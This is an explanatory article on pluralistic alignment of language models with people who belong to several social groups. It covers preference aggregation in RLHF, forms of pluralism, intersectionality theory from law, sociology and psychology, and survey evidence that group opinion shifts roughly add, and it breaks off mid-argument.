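# Aligning language models with people who belong to several social groups at once

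## What it means to align a model with many groups

Pluralistic alignment is an area of AI research that tries to make a language model reflect or serve people with differing values, instead of fitting it to one averaged preference. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing one word or word fragment at a time. Alignment is the adjustment developers make after this first training so that the model's behavior fits human intentions and values.

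People disagree about what they want from a model, often along lines of age, religion, party or country. These are social affiliations, or memberships in groups that can be demographic (age, race), chosen (a party, an online community) or both (religion). Most methods describe a person by one affiliation at a time, though everyone has several. People who share two or more affiliations, such as older Malay women or Black Republicans, form an intersectional group. Identity compositionality is the degree to which the values of an intersectional group follow from the values of the groups that make it up, and researchers dispute how high it is.

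### How training produces one averaged preference

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual way to align a model, which has three steps. First, developers train the model to imitate good answers that people have written. Training an existing model further on chosen examples like this is called fine-tuning. Second, they show people, called annotators, two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, because comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. They use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Third, they adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model produced by the first step.

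The scores usually rest on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The formula uses only the gap between the scores and has no term for the annotator. Liu and colleagues point out that it assumes all annotators form their preferences in the same way.

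Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives a simple case in which the assumption fails: 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats. The score gap that best fits their pooled votes is the logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41 in favor of directness. The standard version of the last training step multiplies the model's original odds of answering directly by e^(gap/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gave the two kinds of answer equally often. With τ at 1, it ends up direct 60% of the time, which happens to match the annotators. With τ at 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, so a 60% majority among annotators produces a model that almost always answers directly. Gârbacea adds that these mismatches accumulate, so a user in the minority on formality,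 detail and style gets a model that is wrong for that user in all three respects.

Pooling also loses a distinction that is important for pluralism, because the pooled score doesn't show whether a population is divided or merely undecided. A gap of 0.41 would also result if every annotator were torn and chose the direct answer six times in ten. An even split pushes the gap to zero and full agreement makes it large, so Gârbacea's claim that a pooled reward model cannot distinguish the two seems too strong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point, in terms of voting, that pooled comparisons yield a score that depends on whom the developers sampled and how they combined the votes, and that there is no neutral "human preference" for the method to recover.

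OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time and that most comparisons received only one labeler's judgment because of cost. OpenAI's researchers conceded that the average labeler's preference may be the wrong target where labelers disagree, and they suggested models that could be conditioned on the preferences of particular groups. Newer datasets collect several votes per comparison, and voters split on a substantial fraction of them, according to *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026).

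### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) proposed three alternatives to aligning a model with one averaged preference, and later work has widely adopted its terms.

- **Overton pluralism**: the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.
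- **Steerable pluralism**: the model follows a stated perspective faithfully, whether that perspective is a value, a school of thought or the outlook of a group.
- **Distributional pluralism**: the model gives each answer as often as the members of a specified population give it.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example that can illustrate all three kinds of pluralism: whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In this hypothetical city, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions and 20% want to keep current access. A model with Overton pluralism lays out all three positions every time. A model with steerable pluralism reasons coherently from the priority it is given, such as access for people with limited mobility. A model with distributional pluralism takes one position per answer, and out of 100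 answers, about 50 back broad expansion, about 30 back exemptions and about 20 back current access. A model trained on pooled comparisons might recommend only broad expansion.

Each form of pluralism can fail in a different way. Overton pluralism requires somebody to decide which answers are reasonable, and a careless choice produces false balance. Distributional pluralism requires a target population, and it reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. Steerable pluralism risks stereotyping people. A model may change its answer when the prompt mentions limited mobility, but, as Wu and Bodhwani stress, only independent evidence of what people with limited mobility think can show that the new answer is faithful to their views.

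The forms can also conflict, and Sorensen and colleagues doubt that a single model can always satisfy all of them. On the streets question, for example, an Overton answer always includes the position of the 20%, but a distributional answer leaves it out four times in five.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary alignment moves models away from distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared the survey answers of people in the United States and Japan with those of models before and after alignment, and the aligned versions were further from the human answers in every comparison. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, the distance from American answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 on a scale where zero means identical distributions. Those models date from 2023 or earlier, but Sorensen's dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), reports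 the same kind of loss from current instruction training. It also presents a training method, Spectrum Tuning, that improves both instruction-following and several kinds of pluralism. The loss therefore seems to come from particular training methods rather than from alignment in general.

Sorensen and colleagues say little about intersectional groups in the original scheme. They allow a steering attribute to be a set of attributes, and they note that some evaluations may need to consider attributes together, but they do not say how a model should combine the attributes in a set.

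### Whose judgments define success

Wu and Bodhwani argue that any claim that a model matches public opinion is incomplete until the developer names the people whose judgments define success. They distinguish three kinds of human reference: a whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup defined by one or more social attributes. A national average and an estimate for people over 65 are different targets, even if they come from the same survey.

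Their clearest illustration is a yes-or-no question and two groups of equal size. In one group 80% say yes, and in the other 20% do. A model reverses the two, predicting 20% for the group that said 80% and 80% for the group that said 20%. Its prediction for the population as a whole is 50%, which is exactly right, while its prediction for each group is badly wrong. Success with the average therefore gives no assurance about the parts. (The reverse calculation, from parts to average, is simple only while the groups do not overlap.)

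Researchers disagree about whether personalization, or fitting a model to one user, is part of the field. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a kind of steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a neighboring subject, because predicting one person's preferences well does not show that a system represents disagreement in a population. Their position seems more useful for questions about groups, although a system with enough information about each user might have little need for group labels.

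Wu and Bodhwani also reviewed work public by October 14, 2026 and collected 70 works on pluralistic alignment and adjacent subjects. Only 29 of these specified both a form of pluralism and an empirically grounded human reference. They sorted these 29 by the three forms of pluralism and the three kinds of reference. Some works fit more than one combination, so there were 38 entries: 4 for Overton pluralism, 16 for steerable and 18 for distributional. All 4 Overton entries concern whole populations, so by the review's criteria no work tested whether a model covers the range of reasonable views within a country or a subgroup.

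Fourteen of the 38 entries in the matrix, from eleven works, concern subgroups, but these are not necessarily studies of people with several affiliations. An entry in the subgroup column may represent a study of men and women, of older religious women, or of groups too small to measure reliably, and Wu and Bodhwani say that their coding does not separate these cases. The difference matters because, as they also note, a model that succeeds on age and on gender separately may still fail on combinations of the two. At most eleven works in the matrix therefore evaluate intersectional groups, and the true number could be much smaller.

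### Measuring how a group differs

To study whether affiliations combine, we need a way to express what a single affiliation contributes. A convenient measure is the opinion shift, which is a group's distribution of answers to a question minus the whole population's distribution. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, illustrate it with a survey question about how much people worry about paying their bills.

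| | A lot | A little | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| People earning $100,000 or more | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Opinion shift | −0.22 | +0.03 | +0.19 |

The shift has a direction, here away from worry, and a size. The usual measure of size is the total variation distance, which adds up the differences without regard to sign and divides by two:

TV = ½ × (0.22 + 0.03 + 0.19) = 0.22

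The sum is divided by two because it counts each change of answer twice, once for the answer a person leaves and once for the answer they move to. The result means that 22% of the high earners would have to change their answers for the group to match the population. The same measure can be used for a model's errors. In the example of the two reversed groups, the distance is zero for the population and 0.6 for each group.

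Even when the distance is small, a model can leave out a minority opinion entirely. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, a subgroup splits 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 among three answers, and a model predicts 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The distance is only 0.1, but the model assigns no probability to the answer that a tenth of the subgroup chose.

The simplest theory of how affiliations combine is additive composition, the rule that an intersectional group's opinion shift is the sum of its component groups' shifts. Suppose an invented second group has a shift of +0.05, −0.01 and −0.04 on the same question as the high earners. Adding the two groups' shifts gives −0.17, +0.02 and +0.15, so the rule predicts that the answers of people who belong to both groups will be distributed 0.17, 0.42 and 0.41. The interaction effect is whatever the additive rule leaves unexplained. If a survey of those people instead found 0.25,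 0.42 and 0.33, the interaction effect would be +0.08, zero and −0.08. Strong identity compositionality does not require addition, since some other rule might also derive the whole from the parts, but addition is the natural rule to try first.

### More combinations than people

Researchers derive the values of an intersectional group because the numbers involved make it difficult to ask its members directly. Surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, show the scale of this difficulty. Pew regularly questions a standing panel of Americans, and each round is called a wave. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) turned 15 of these polls into OpinionQA, a dataset for comparing models with 60 demographic groups. Rennard and Xypolopoulos went back to the individual responses behind it to study combinations of these groups.

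They described each respondent by seven attributes: age (4 values), gender (2), race (6), income (5), party (3), religion (5) and education (6). These attributes give 31 single values and 405 possible pairs, such as Black and Republican. They also included 1,355 triples, but only those that leave out education; including it would give 2,885. They used a group's answers to a question only if at least 20 members had responded. The waves had between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents. The table below extends the count to all seven attributes and divides the respondents evenly among the groups, assuming that everyone answered every demographic question.

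| Attributes combined | Possible groups | Average members, largest wave | Average members, smallest wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2,308 | 570 |
| 2 | 405 | 530 | 131 |
| 3 | 2,885 | 124 | 31 |
| 4 | 12,074 | 30 | 7 |
| 5 | 29,604 | 7 | 2 |
| 6 | 39,240 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 7 | 21,600 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |

These averages are generous because real populations are uneven. Rennard and Xypolopoulos note that a single wave of a major American panel contains roughly thirty Black Republicans, a group defined by only two attributes. The seven attributes also leave out many others, including region, occupation and membership in any online community.

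Twenty or thirty respondents are too few to reveal most differences of opinion. Rennard and Xypolopoulos calculate that on a question with four equally popular answers, a sample of 20 will differ from the group's true distribution by a total variation distance of about 0.15 through chance alone. With 100 respondents the figure is about 0.07. Typical opinion shifts in their data are between 0.04 and 0.09, so in a sample of 20 the noise is larger than the shifts. The noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, and by their formula about 300 respondents would bring it down to 0.04. A pollster with enough time and money can recruit 300 Black Republicans, but nobody will recruit 300 people for each of 21,600 full profiles.

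Language models appear to offer a way around this shortage. In persona prompting, a researcher instructs a model to answer as a person with stated characteristics, and can easily add a fourth or fifth. Developers can also fine-tune a model on the recorded answers of groups and hope that it generalizes sensibly to combinations that were rare or absent in the data. With either method, the model has to infer an intersectional group's values without a large sample of its members, and this would be most useful for the groups with the fewest real people to check its answers against.

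If additive composition held exactly, the population's answers and 31 opinion shifts would be enough to predict the answers for all 21,600 profiles. But if interaction effects are large, even perfect knowledge of the 31 shifts would give wrong answers for many profiles, and the errors could be found only by asking the people those profiles describe.

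## Theories of how group memberships combine in one person

Sociologists, legal scholars, philosophers and psychologists have all asked how several group memberships combine in one person. Most of them wanted to explain individuality, discrimination or loyalty rather than predict survey answers, so deriving a rule like additive composition from their theories takes some interpretation.

### Crossing groups and the individual

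The German sociologist Georg Simmel (1858–1918) linked modern individuality to membership in intersecting groups. In *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel* (1925), an English account of Simmel's work, Nicholas Spykman recounts that medieval corporations involved the whole personality of their members. Modern associations serve particular purposes, involve only part of a person, and cut across the family, the local community and the nation. Someone might share a trade with one group and a faith with another, and hardly anyone else would belong to both.

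Simmel compared groups to coordinates, according to Thrower's notes on his essay "The Web of Group-Affiliations". Each additional membership locates a person more precisely, and a unique pattern of memberships makes the person an individual. The Pew surveys fit this picture, since most profiles combining seven attributes had no respondents.

But a coordinate system only locates things. Nobody can find a mountain's height by adding a number for its latitude to a number for its longitude. Simmel's account similarly explains why combinations of memberships are so individual, but leaves open whether a person's values can be calculated from them. *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel* also describes his view that a person in several groups loses the certainty of belonging to only one and takes on new tasks. When the groups expect different things, the person has to settle the conflict somehow, and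 later theories can be read as rival accounts of how.

### The General Motors case

The American legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw gave the study of combined memberships its usual name, intersectionality, in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989). She argued that courts, feminist theorists and antiracist movements treated race and sex as separate categories. In practice, they then understood sex discrimination as what happened to white women and race discrimination as what happened to Black men or middle-class Black people.

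Her first example is a lawsuit that five Black women brought against General Motors and their union in 1975. They argued that the company's "last hired, first fired" rule for layoffs carried earlier discrimination forward. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the St. Louis plant employed one Black woman, a janitor, before 1970 and hired 154 more from 1970 to 1973, almost all of them in 1973. In January 1974 a recession led the company to cut the plant's workforce by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378, and every Black woman except the janitor lost her job.

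A district court ruled in 1976 that the plaintiffs could sue over race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". The company had employed women, all of them white, for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, so the court reasoned that the seniority system had no past sex discrimination to perpetuate. It dismissed the race discrimination complaint and recommended joining it to another suit against the company, although the plaintiffs objected that theirs was not purely a race claim. The judge also worried about creating new protected classes governed only by "the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

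The Eighth Circuit did not fully accept this reasoning. After two new Supreme Court decisions, it upheld part of the result on other grounds and sent part of the case back. Crenshaw notes that other courts have held that the law protects Black women as such. The district court's ruling therefore doesn't reliably represent American law, but it illustrates a mistake in method well.

An invented example shows how complete the mistake can be. Suppose an employer receives equal numbers of applications from four groups and hires them at these rates:

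| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Black applicants | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| All applicants | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An employer can hire men and women at the same rate, and Black and white applicants at the same rate, while a Black woman's chance of being hired is only two-thirds that of a Black man or a white woman. Separate tests for sex and race discrimination would find nothing. Differences will rarely cancel so perfectly in practice. The district court missed the pattern at General Motors because it used a cruder test and asked only whether the company had hired women. The company passed because it had hired white women in its upholstery department.

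Courts have also made the opposite error. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter* (Ninth Circuit, 1983), a Black woman alleged discrimination in promotions. Because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, the courts did not let her represent all women and limited her to statistics about Black women. There were so few Black women that promoting just two would have produced the number of Black female supervisors the court expected, and it did not accept the figures as sufficient initial proof of discrimination. Pollsters face the same sample-size problem with small intersectional groups.

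Crenshaw acknowledges that her complaints seem inconsistent, since she faults one court for treating Black women as the same as other women and another for treating them as too different. She answers by comparing discrimination to traffic at an intersection, where an accident can be caused by cars coming from one direction, from another, or from several at once. Black women sometimes experience discrimination much as white women or Black men do. Often they suffer the combined effects of practices that discriminate by race and practices that discriminate by sex. And sometimes they suffer discrimination specifically as Black women, which is not the sum of race and sex discrimination.

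The combined effects in this list are close to additive, so Crenshaw does not deny that disadvantages sometimes add together. Elsewhere in the article she makes the stronger claim that the intersectional experience "is greater than the sum of racism and sexism". The two are compatible if she means that disadvantages sometimes add together, but that no court or movement should assume this in advance.

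### Is non-addition a premise or a finding?

Black feminists had rejected the separation of race and sex before Crenshaw wrote. The Combahee River Collective, a Black feminist group, declared in 1977 that they found it "difficult to separate race from class from sex oppression". Cole (2009) quotes this passage in *Intersectionality and research in psychology* and calls the collective's statement one of the earliest expressions of the idea.

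In 2008, the psychologist Lisa Bowleg objected to treating a person's identity as the sum of their group memberships, writing that Black plus lesbian plus woman does not equal Black lesbian woman. Drawing on research with Black lesbians, she argued that researchers who use ordinary methods of measurement and analysis assume addition before they collect any data. For example, a questionnaire with separate sections on racism, sexism and homophobia has no place to record an event that involved all three.

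The political scientist Ange-Marie Hancock defined intersectional research differently in 2007. She distinguished it from research that treats one category, such as race, as primary, and from research that includes several categories but fixes the relationship between them beforehand. Intersectional research, in her definition, includes several categories and treats their relationship as an open empirical question. A finding that the effects of two memberships add would therefore count as an intersectional result. Under Bowleg's definition, the researcher would probably have used the wrong instrument. Hancock's definition is more useful for predicting opinions because data can show whether the effects add or interact. Bowleg's warning still applies to the choice of questions, since a survey can only find interaction effects on subjects it asks about.

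Scholars use the word "intersectionality" for different things. Gasdaglis and Madva found it applied to the nature of social kinds, oppression, experience, the limits of antidiscrimination law and statistical technique. Bernstein, in *The Metaphysics of Intersectionality*, focuses on the identities themselves and asks what people mean by calling them inseparable. They cannot mean that everyone who has one identity also has the other, since many women are not Black. Nor can they mean that the identities are inseparable in thought, because a Black woman can easily wonder how her life would have gone if she had been a man.

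Bernstein then borrows a distinction from the philosophy of composition between parts that lose their identity in the whole, like eggs in a cake, and parts that keep it, like beams in a house. If "Black" and "woman" were like the eggs, Black women would be neither Black nor women, and sexism that other women also face could not explain any of their treatment. Bernstein therefore keeps the component identities intact and treats intersectionality as a matter of which categories explain which. In her view, the category "Black woman" is prior to "Black" and "woman" and helps to explain them, instead of being built out of them.

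Survey results can also be calculated in this direction, from intersectional groups to component groups. The figure for women is a weighted average of the figures for Black women, white women and all other women, so anyone who knows the intersectional groups' answers and sizes can always calculate the component groups' answers. Identity compositionality concerns the reverse calculation, which may not succeed. Bernstein's thesis does not settle whether it does, because opinions could add exactly even if intersectional categories came first in every explanation.

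A causal reading is closer to something researchers can measure. Bright, Malinsky and Thompson proposed in 2016 that many intersectional claims are claims about cause and effect, which scientists can draw as causal diagrams and test. Bernstein summarizes the idea as the claim that intersecting systems of power produce effects they would not produce if they did not intersect. The hiring table is a simple case if we assume that the employer's treatment of race and sex caused the differences. In that case, being Black raises a man's chance of being hired by 20 points and lowers a woman's by 20 points, so no single number for the effect of race could describe both.

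Opinion shifts are weaker evidence than this, because they only describe differences between groups. People who earn $100,000 or more worry less about their bills, but some of the difference may come from their age or education. Such a shift can still be good enough for prediction, but it isn't necessarily the effect of the membership itself.

### Four ways of holding several identities

Psychologists have studied the question from the point of view of the person who holds the memberships. In *Social Identity Complexity*, a 2002 review article, Roccas and Brewer examined how people see the relationships among their own groups. Someone who thinks that two of her groups contain nearly the same people has a simple identity structure, and someone who sees little overlap has a complex one. Roccas and Brewer described four ways of dealing with memberships that do not coincide, each of which leads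 to a different ingroup (the people someone regards as "us"). *Similarly Torn, Differentially Shorn?*, a study of conflicts between roles, illustrates the four ways with a woman who is a scientist. The ingroups in the table follow from that study's definitions.

| Way of holding the identities | Her ingroup |
|---|---|
| Intersection | Other women scientists |
| Dominance | All scientists, whatever their sex, if "scientist" is her primary identity |
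| Compartmentalization | Scientists while she is at work, and women in settings where that identity matters |
| Merger | All women and all scientists |

*Connecting groups and behaviours* describes the ways a person can combine group identities as a continuum, from reducing them to one category to recognizing all of them in their most inclusive form. With intersection, a person who belongs to two groups counts only people in both as "us", while with merger they count everyone in either group.

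Researchers have found the four types hard to observe separately. In *How does ethnic minority youth's dual self-identification affect ... friendship networks?*, Chen, Stark and colleagues (2026) used data on about 2,000 students in German schools, 45% of whom identified with both Germany and an ethnic minority. They combined merger and compartmentalization into one type because both extend the ingroup to members of either group. Very few students fit the intersection type, for example by feeling strongly German-Turkish but only weakly German or Turkish. Friendship patterns were similar across the types of dual identifier. This suggests that how people organize their identities may reveal little about their behavior, but the evidence against the theory is limited because there were too few students to examine every type properly.

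Inferring opinions from identities is even less certain. A woman may think of herself as a scientist first and still hold the views on childcare that are typical of women scientists. Roccas and Brewer's types can therefore suggest rules for combining group memberships, but a rule may describe a group's answers well even if none of its members think of themselves in the corresponding way.

### Rival rules for the same numbers

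Suppose that 50% of a population agree with a statement, along with 60% of group A and 70% of group B. What percentage of people who belong to both groups should we expect to agree?

| Rule | Prediction for people in both groups |
|---|---|
| Addition | 80% |
| Averaging | 65% |
| Dominance | 60% if A dominates, 70% if B does |
| Interaction effect | 80% plus or minus an amount that only data on these people can supply |
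| Context | 60% on topics that bring A to mind, 70% on topics that bring B to mind |

Addition starts from the population's 50% and adds both opinion shifts, 10 points for A and 20 for B, to reach 80%. Averaging takes the midpoint of the two groups' figures, 65%, or another point between them if one membership weighs more. Dominance corresponds to Roccas and Brewer's type of the same name. An interaction effect corresponds most naturally to their intersection type and to Crenshaw's discrimination against Black women as such. The context rule corresponds to compartmentalization and also has roots in an older view in social psychology that identities compete for attention. *Achieving Harmony among Different Social Identities within the Self-Concept* gives the example of a woman who acts less as a mother the more she acts as a lawyer. Merger is harder to match to a single rule, since a person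 who gives both identities full weight could end up at 80%, as under addition, or at 65%, as under averaging.

Verbal theories often leave open how group memberships combine. Martin-Gutierrez, Cartier van Dissel and Karimi (2024), in *The hidden architecture of connections*, make this point about friendship and write out several possible formulas. Suppose one student would befriend another with probability 0.6 judging by sex alone and 0.7 judging by nationality alone. If the student considers only one of the two attributes, chosen at random, the probability of friendship is the average, 0.65. If the student must accept the other on both attributes, it is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If either is enough, it is 1 − (0.4 × 0.3) = 0.88. All three formulas fit the statement that both attributes matter, but they give very different probabilities.

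Some combinations of groups distinguish the rules better than others. When both groups lean the same way, as in the table, only addition and an interaction effect can predict that people in both groups lean further than the more extreme group. A survey result of 80% would count heavily against averaging and dominance. But if 60% of A and 40% of B agreed, addition and averaging would both predict 50% for people in both. Black Republicans belong to groups that lean in opposite directions on many American political questions, so they are useful for testing dominance but often not for distinguishing addition from averaging.

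**The additive formula.** In general, addition predicts

p(AB) = p(A) + p(B) − p(population)

where p(AB) is the proportion of people in both groups who agree. The formula subtracts the population's figure because p(A) and p(B) each already contain it, and it should count only once.

The formula can predict values below 0% or above 100%. If 80% of A, 90% of B and 50% of the population agree, it predicts 120%. The problem grows with the number of memberships. If 50% of the population and 60% of each of six groups agree, the formula predicts 110% for someone who belongs to all six.

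The usual remedy is to add on a different scale. The odds of agreement are p/(1 − p), so 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5 and 70% to odds of about 2.33. The logarithm of the odds can take any value from minus infinity to plus infinity, and converting it back always gives a proportion between 0 and 1. The rule becomes

log-odds(AB) = log-odds(A) + log-odds(B) − log-odds(population)

Adding the logarithms of odds is equivalent to multiplying the odds. In the original example, the predicted odds are 1.5 × 2.33 / 1 = 3.5, or 78%, close to the 80% from simple addition. In the example where simple addition failed, the predicted odds are 4 × 9 / 1 = 36, or 97%, which is a possible value. For questions with more than two answers, a similar rule multiplies the two groups' proportions for each answer, divides by the population's proportion, and rescales the results so they sum to 1.

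The log-odds scale has drawbacks too. It gives no finite value for a group in which everyone or no one agrees, since the odds are then infinite or zero. The choice of scale also affects what counts as an interaction effect. If a survey finds exactly 80%, there is no interaction effect on the percentage scale but a small positive one on the log-odds scale. Researchers therefore have to name the scale when they report whether memberships add.

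**Overlapping groups.** The additive formula can also fail when group memberships are correlated. Suppose that 30% of people in neither group agree, and that belonging to A and belonging to B each add 20 points independently, so that 70% of people in both groups agree. If each group contains half the population and belonging to A does not change the chance of belonging to B, then 60% of each group and 50% of the population agree, and the additive formula correctly gives 70% for people in both.

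Now suppose that 80% of the people in each group also belong to the other. Each group's figure rises to 66%, because most of its members also gain the other group's 20 points. The population figure stays at 50%, so the formula predicts 82% for people in both groups. The true figure is still 70%, and a researcher would record an interaction effect of −12 points, although neither membership changes what the other contributes. Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues warn of the same problem in friendship data, where a preference for people of similar income can look like a preference for people of the same race. A regression that estimates each membership's contribution while holding the other constant avoids the error, but it needs data on individuals, not just the groups' overall figures.

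Group sizes also limit how large an interaction effect can be. If A and B each contain half the population and are uncorrelated, the figures of 50%, 60% and 70% mean that support among people in both groups must be between 60% and 100%, because a figure below 60% would require fewer than zero supporters among people in neither group. But if each group is a tenth of the population and only 5% of its members belong to the other, support among people in both groups could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The component groups' answers therefore constrain estimates least for small intersectional groups, which also have the fewest people to survey.

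### Opinions, disadvantages and experiences

The claim that group memberships add up can be about opinions, disadvantages or experiences. Crenshaw's examples concern disadvantages, the Combahee River Collective described experiences as well, and a developer who wants a model to match survey answers is interested in opinions. People debating the claim often switch between these meanings without saying so.

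Opinions can add across group memberships even when disadvantages in the same people do not. Suppose a survey asks the applicants in the hiring table whether they would prefer shorter working hours, and 40% of the white men, 50% of the white women, 50% of the Black men and 60% of the Black women say yes. Overall, 55% of women, 55% of Black applicants and 50% of everyone say yes. Adding the rates for women and Black applicants and subtracting the overall rate gives 55 + 55 − 50 = 60, which is exactly the rate for Black women. For hiring, the same formula predicts that the employer will hire 50% of Black women, but the employer hires 40%. A developer who learned that opinions add would have good reason to predict survey answers by adding the shifts for race and sex, but this finding would not justify checking a hiring system for race bias and sex bias only separately.

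Two disadvantages can also combine into less than their sum, whereas Crenshaw emphasized cases where they combine into more. Robert Livingston, a lecturer in public policy at Harvard University, asked 84 nonblack participants to react to a fictional executive described as either tough or caring. *Intersectionality*, an article on gender and other sources of bias, reports that participants rated white women and Black men worse when they were described as tough. Adding the two penalties would predict a larger one for tough Black women, but participants did not penalize them and rated them much as they rated white men. The experiment shows that two disadvantages can cancel in a particular situation, but it was small, covers one kind of judgment, and does not show that Black women have an advantage in reaching executive positions. It also did not measure Black women's own opinions, so it is not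 evidence for or against the idea that the effects of race and gender on those opinions add together.

Whether disadvantages count as additive depends on the units, just as it depends on the scale for opinions. If one group earns 20% less than average and another earns 10% less, adding the percentages predicts a loss of 30% for people in both. Multiplying the proportions that remain, 0.8 and 0.9, predicts 28%. Economists who work with the logarithm of wages would call the second result additive.

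It is less clear what adding experiences would mean, because they have no agreed unit. Bernstein cites the novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie, who was stopped and questioned on her way into an expensive hotel in her Nigerian hometown. Adichie explains that staff assume a Nigerian woman on her own is a sex worker, but do not harass a man who enters the same hotel. Bernstein thinks that Adichie's being Nigerian and her being a woman each partly explain the incident, even if the treatment is directed at Nigerian women in particular.

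Additive survey answers are not evidence that the experiences behind them are additive, because people with quite different experiences can give the same answer. Suppose a survey asked hotel guests whether the staff had treated them with respect, and the answers of Nigerian women were exactly what adding the separate effects of nationality and gender predicts. The percentage would be the same whether the staff had suspected these women of sex work or had merely been slow to bring their luggage. An interaction effect in opinions also does not show that a group has a distinctive experience of oppression. Wealthy Republicans might hold views on taxation that the separate effects of wealth and party do not predict, and they would then be an intersectional group with a large interaction effect and no shared disadvantage.

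## Surveys of how real people's group memberships combine

The best survey evidence suggests that the opinion shifts associated with each group roughly add up when a person belongs to several. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested this on 15 waves of Pew data from 2017 to 2021. Each wave asked 67 to 128 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as crime, religion, the economy and race. The researchers used Pew's survey weights to make the samples resemble the American population.

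Some attributes shift opinion much more than others. The average shift, measured by total variation distance, was 0.088 for religion, 0.080 for race, 0.071 for party and 0.039 for gender. Religion had the largest effect in most survey waves, race had the largest on crime and the economy, and party had the largest only in the political waves.

### Two weights close to one

For each pair of groups, Rennard and Xypolopoulos looked for the two weights, α and β, that bring this formula closest to the truth:

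shift(AB) ≈ α × shift(A) + β × shift(B)

Suppose a question has three answers. Group A's shifts are +10, −10 and 0 points, and group B's are 0, −6 and +6. The rival rules for combining memberships then imply different weights.

| Rule | Predicted shift for people in both groups | α and β |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | +10, −16, +6 | 1 and 1 |
| Averaging | +5, −8, +3 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| A dominates | +10, −10, 0 | 1 and 0 |

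They fitted the weights on every question for every pair with at least 100 respondents. They left out about 6% of cases, in which the two shifts were so nearly parallel that no calculation could separate the weights. The median weights were 0.95 and 0.95. The median total was 1.83, where addition implies 2 and both averaging and dominance imply 1. (Medians do not add up exactly, so the total need not be 1.90.)

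They also compared addition with dominance directly. For each question, they checked whether the pair's real shift was closer in direction to the sum of the two component shifts or to the better-matching component alone. The sum was closer in 44.4% of 236,752 comparisons. A share below half doesn't rule out addition, because the better component is chosen after the fact and sampling noise decides many close comparisons. Even in simulated surveys of a perfectly additive population, the sum was closer only 49.3% of the time.

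The size of the shifts supports a similar conclusion. Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured a group's distinctiveness by squaring its difference from the population on each answer and adding the squares. For the high earners who worried less about their bills, this is 0.22² + 0.03² + 0.19², or about 0.085. The average pair scored 0.0147 after a correction for sampling noise. Real pairs were very slightly less distinctive than addition predicts, by 0.0008 (95% confidence interval 0.0006 to 0.0011). Overlap between groups could explain this, because the additive formula then counts part of a shift twice.

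The average surplus could be near zero even if interaction effects exist, because effects that push groups away from the population could cancel out effects that pull them back. The size of the additive prediction's error is a better check. On average, the prediction differed from the pair's real answers by a total variation distance of 0.062. Two random halves of the same group differed by 0.120, which implies chance error of roughly 0.06 in the figures for a whole group. The additive prediction's error was therefore about as large as chance alone would produce.

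Modest interactions are still possible. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so typical interaction effects of 0.02 would raise the average miss only from 0.060 to about 0.063, even though 0.02 is a quarter to a half of a typical opinion shift. The test is also slightly circular, because the members of a pair belong to both component groups. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos took the component shifts from one random half of the respondents and the pair's answers from the other, the error was 0.106, still below the 0.134 difference between two random halves of the same pair.

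The results also can't show whether group shifts add up in percentage points or in log-odds. If 50% of the population, 56% of group A and 58% of group B agree with a statement, adding the shifts in percentage points predicts 64% agreement among people in both groups, and adding them in log-odds predicts 63.7%. Most shifts in the Pew data are about this small, so the two rules would be hard to distinguish even with much larger samples.

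More seriously, these tests of weights and surplus cover only pairs with at least 100 respondents, which usually leaves out Black Republicans.

### Why additive groups become more distinctive

Squared distinctiveness rose from 0.0082 for groups defined by one attribute to 0.0147 for two and 0.0204 for three, a 2.5-fold increase. Small groups look distinctive by chance alone, so Rennard and Xypolopoulos subtracted the expected noise before comparing them.

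This increase is consistent with the near-zero surplus, because adding the separate effects of memberships produces it without any interaction effect. Suppose every membership moves support for a policy by 10 points, half of them up and half down, and the directions are unrelated.

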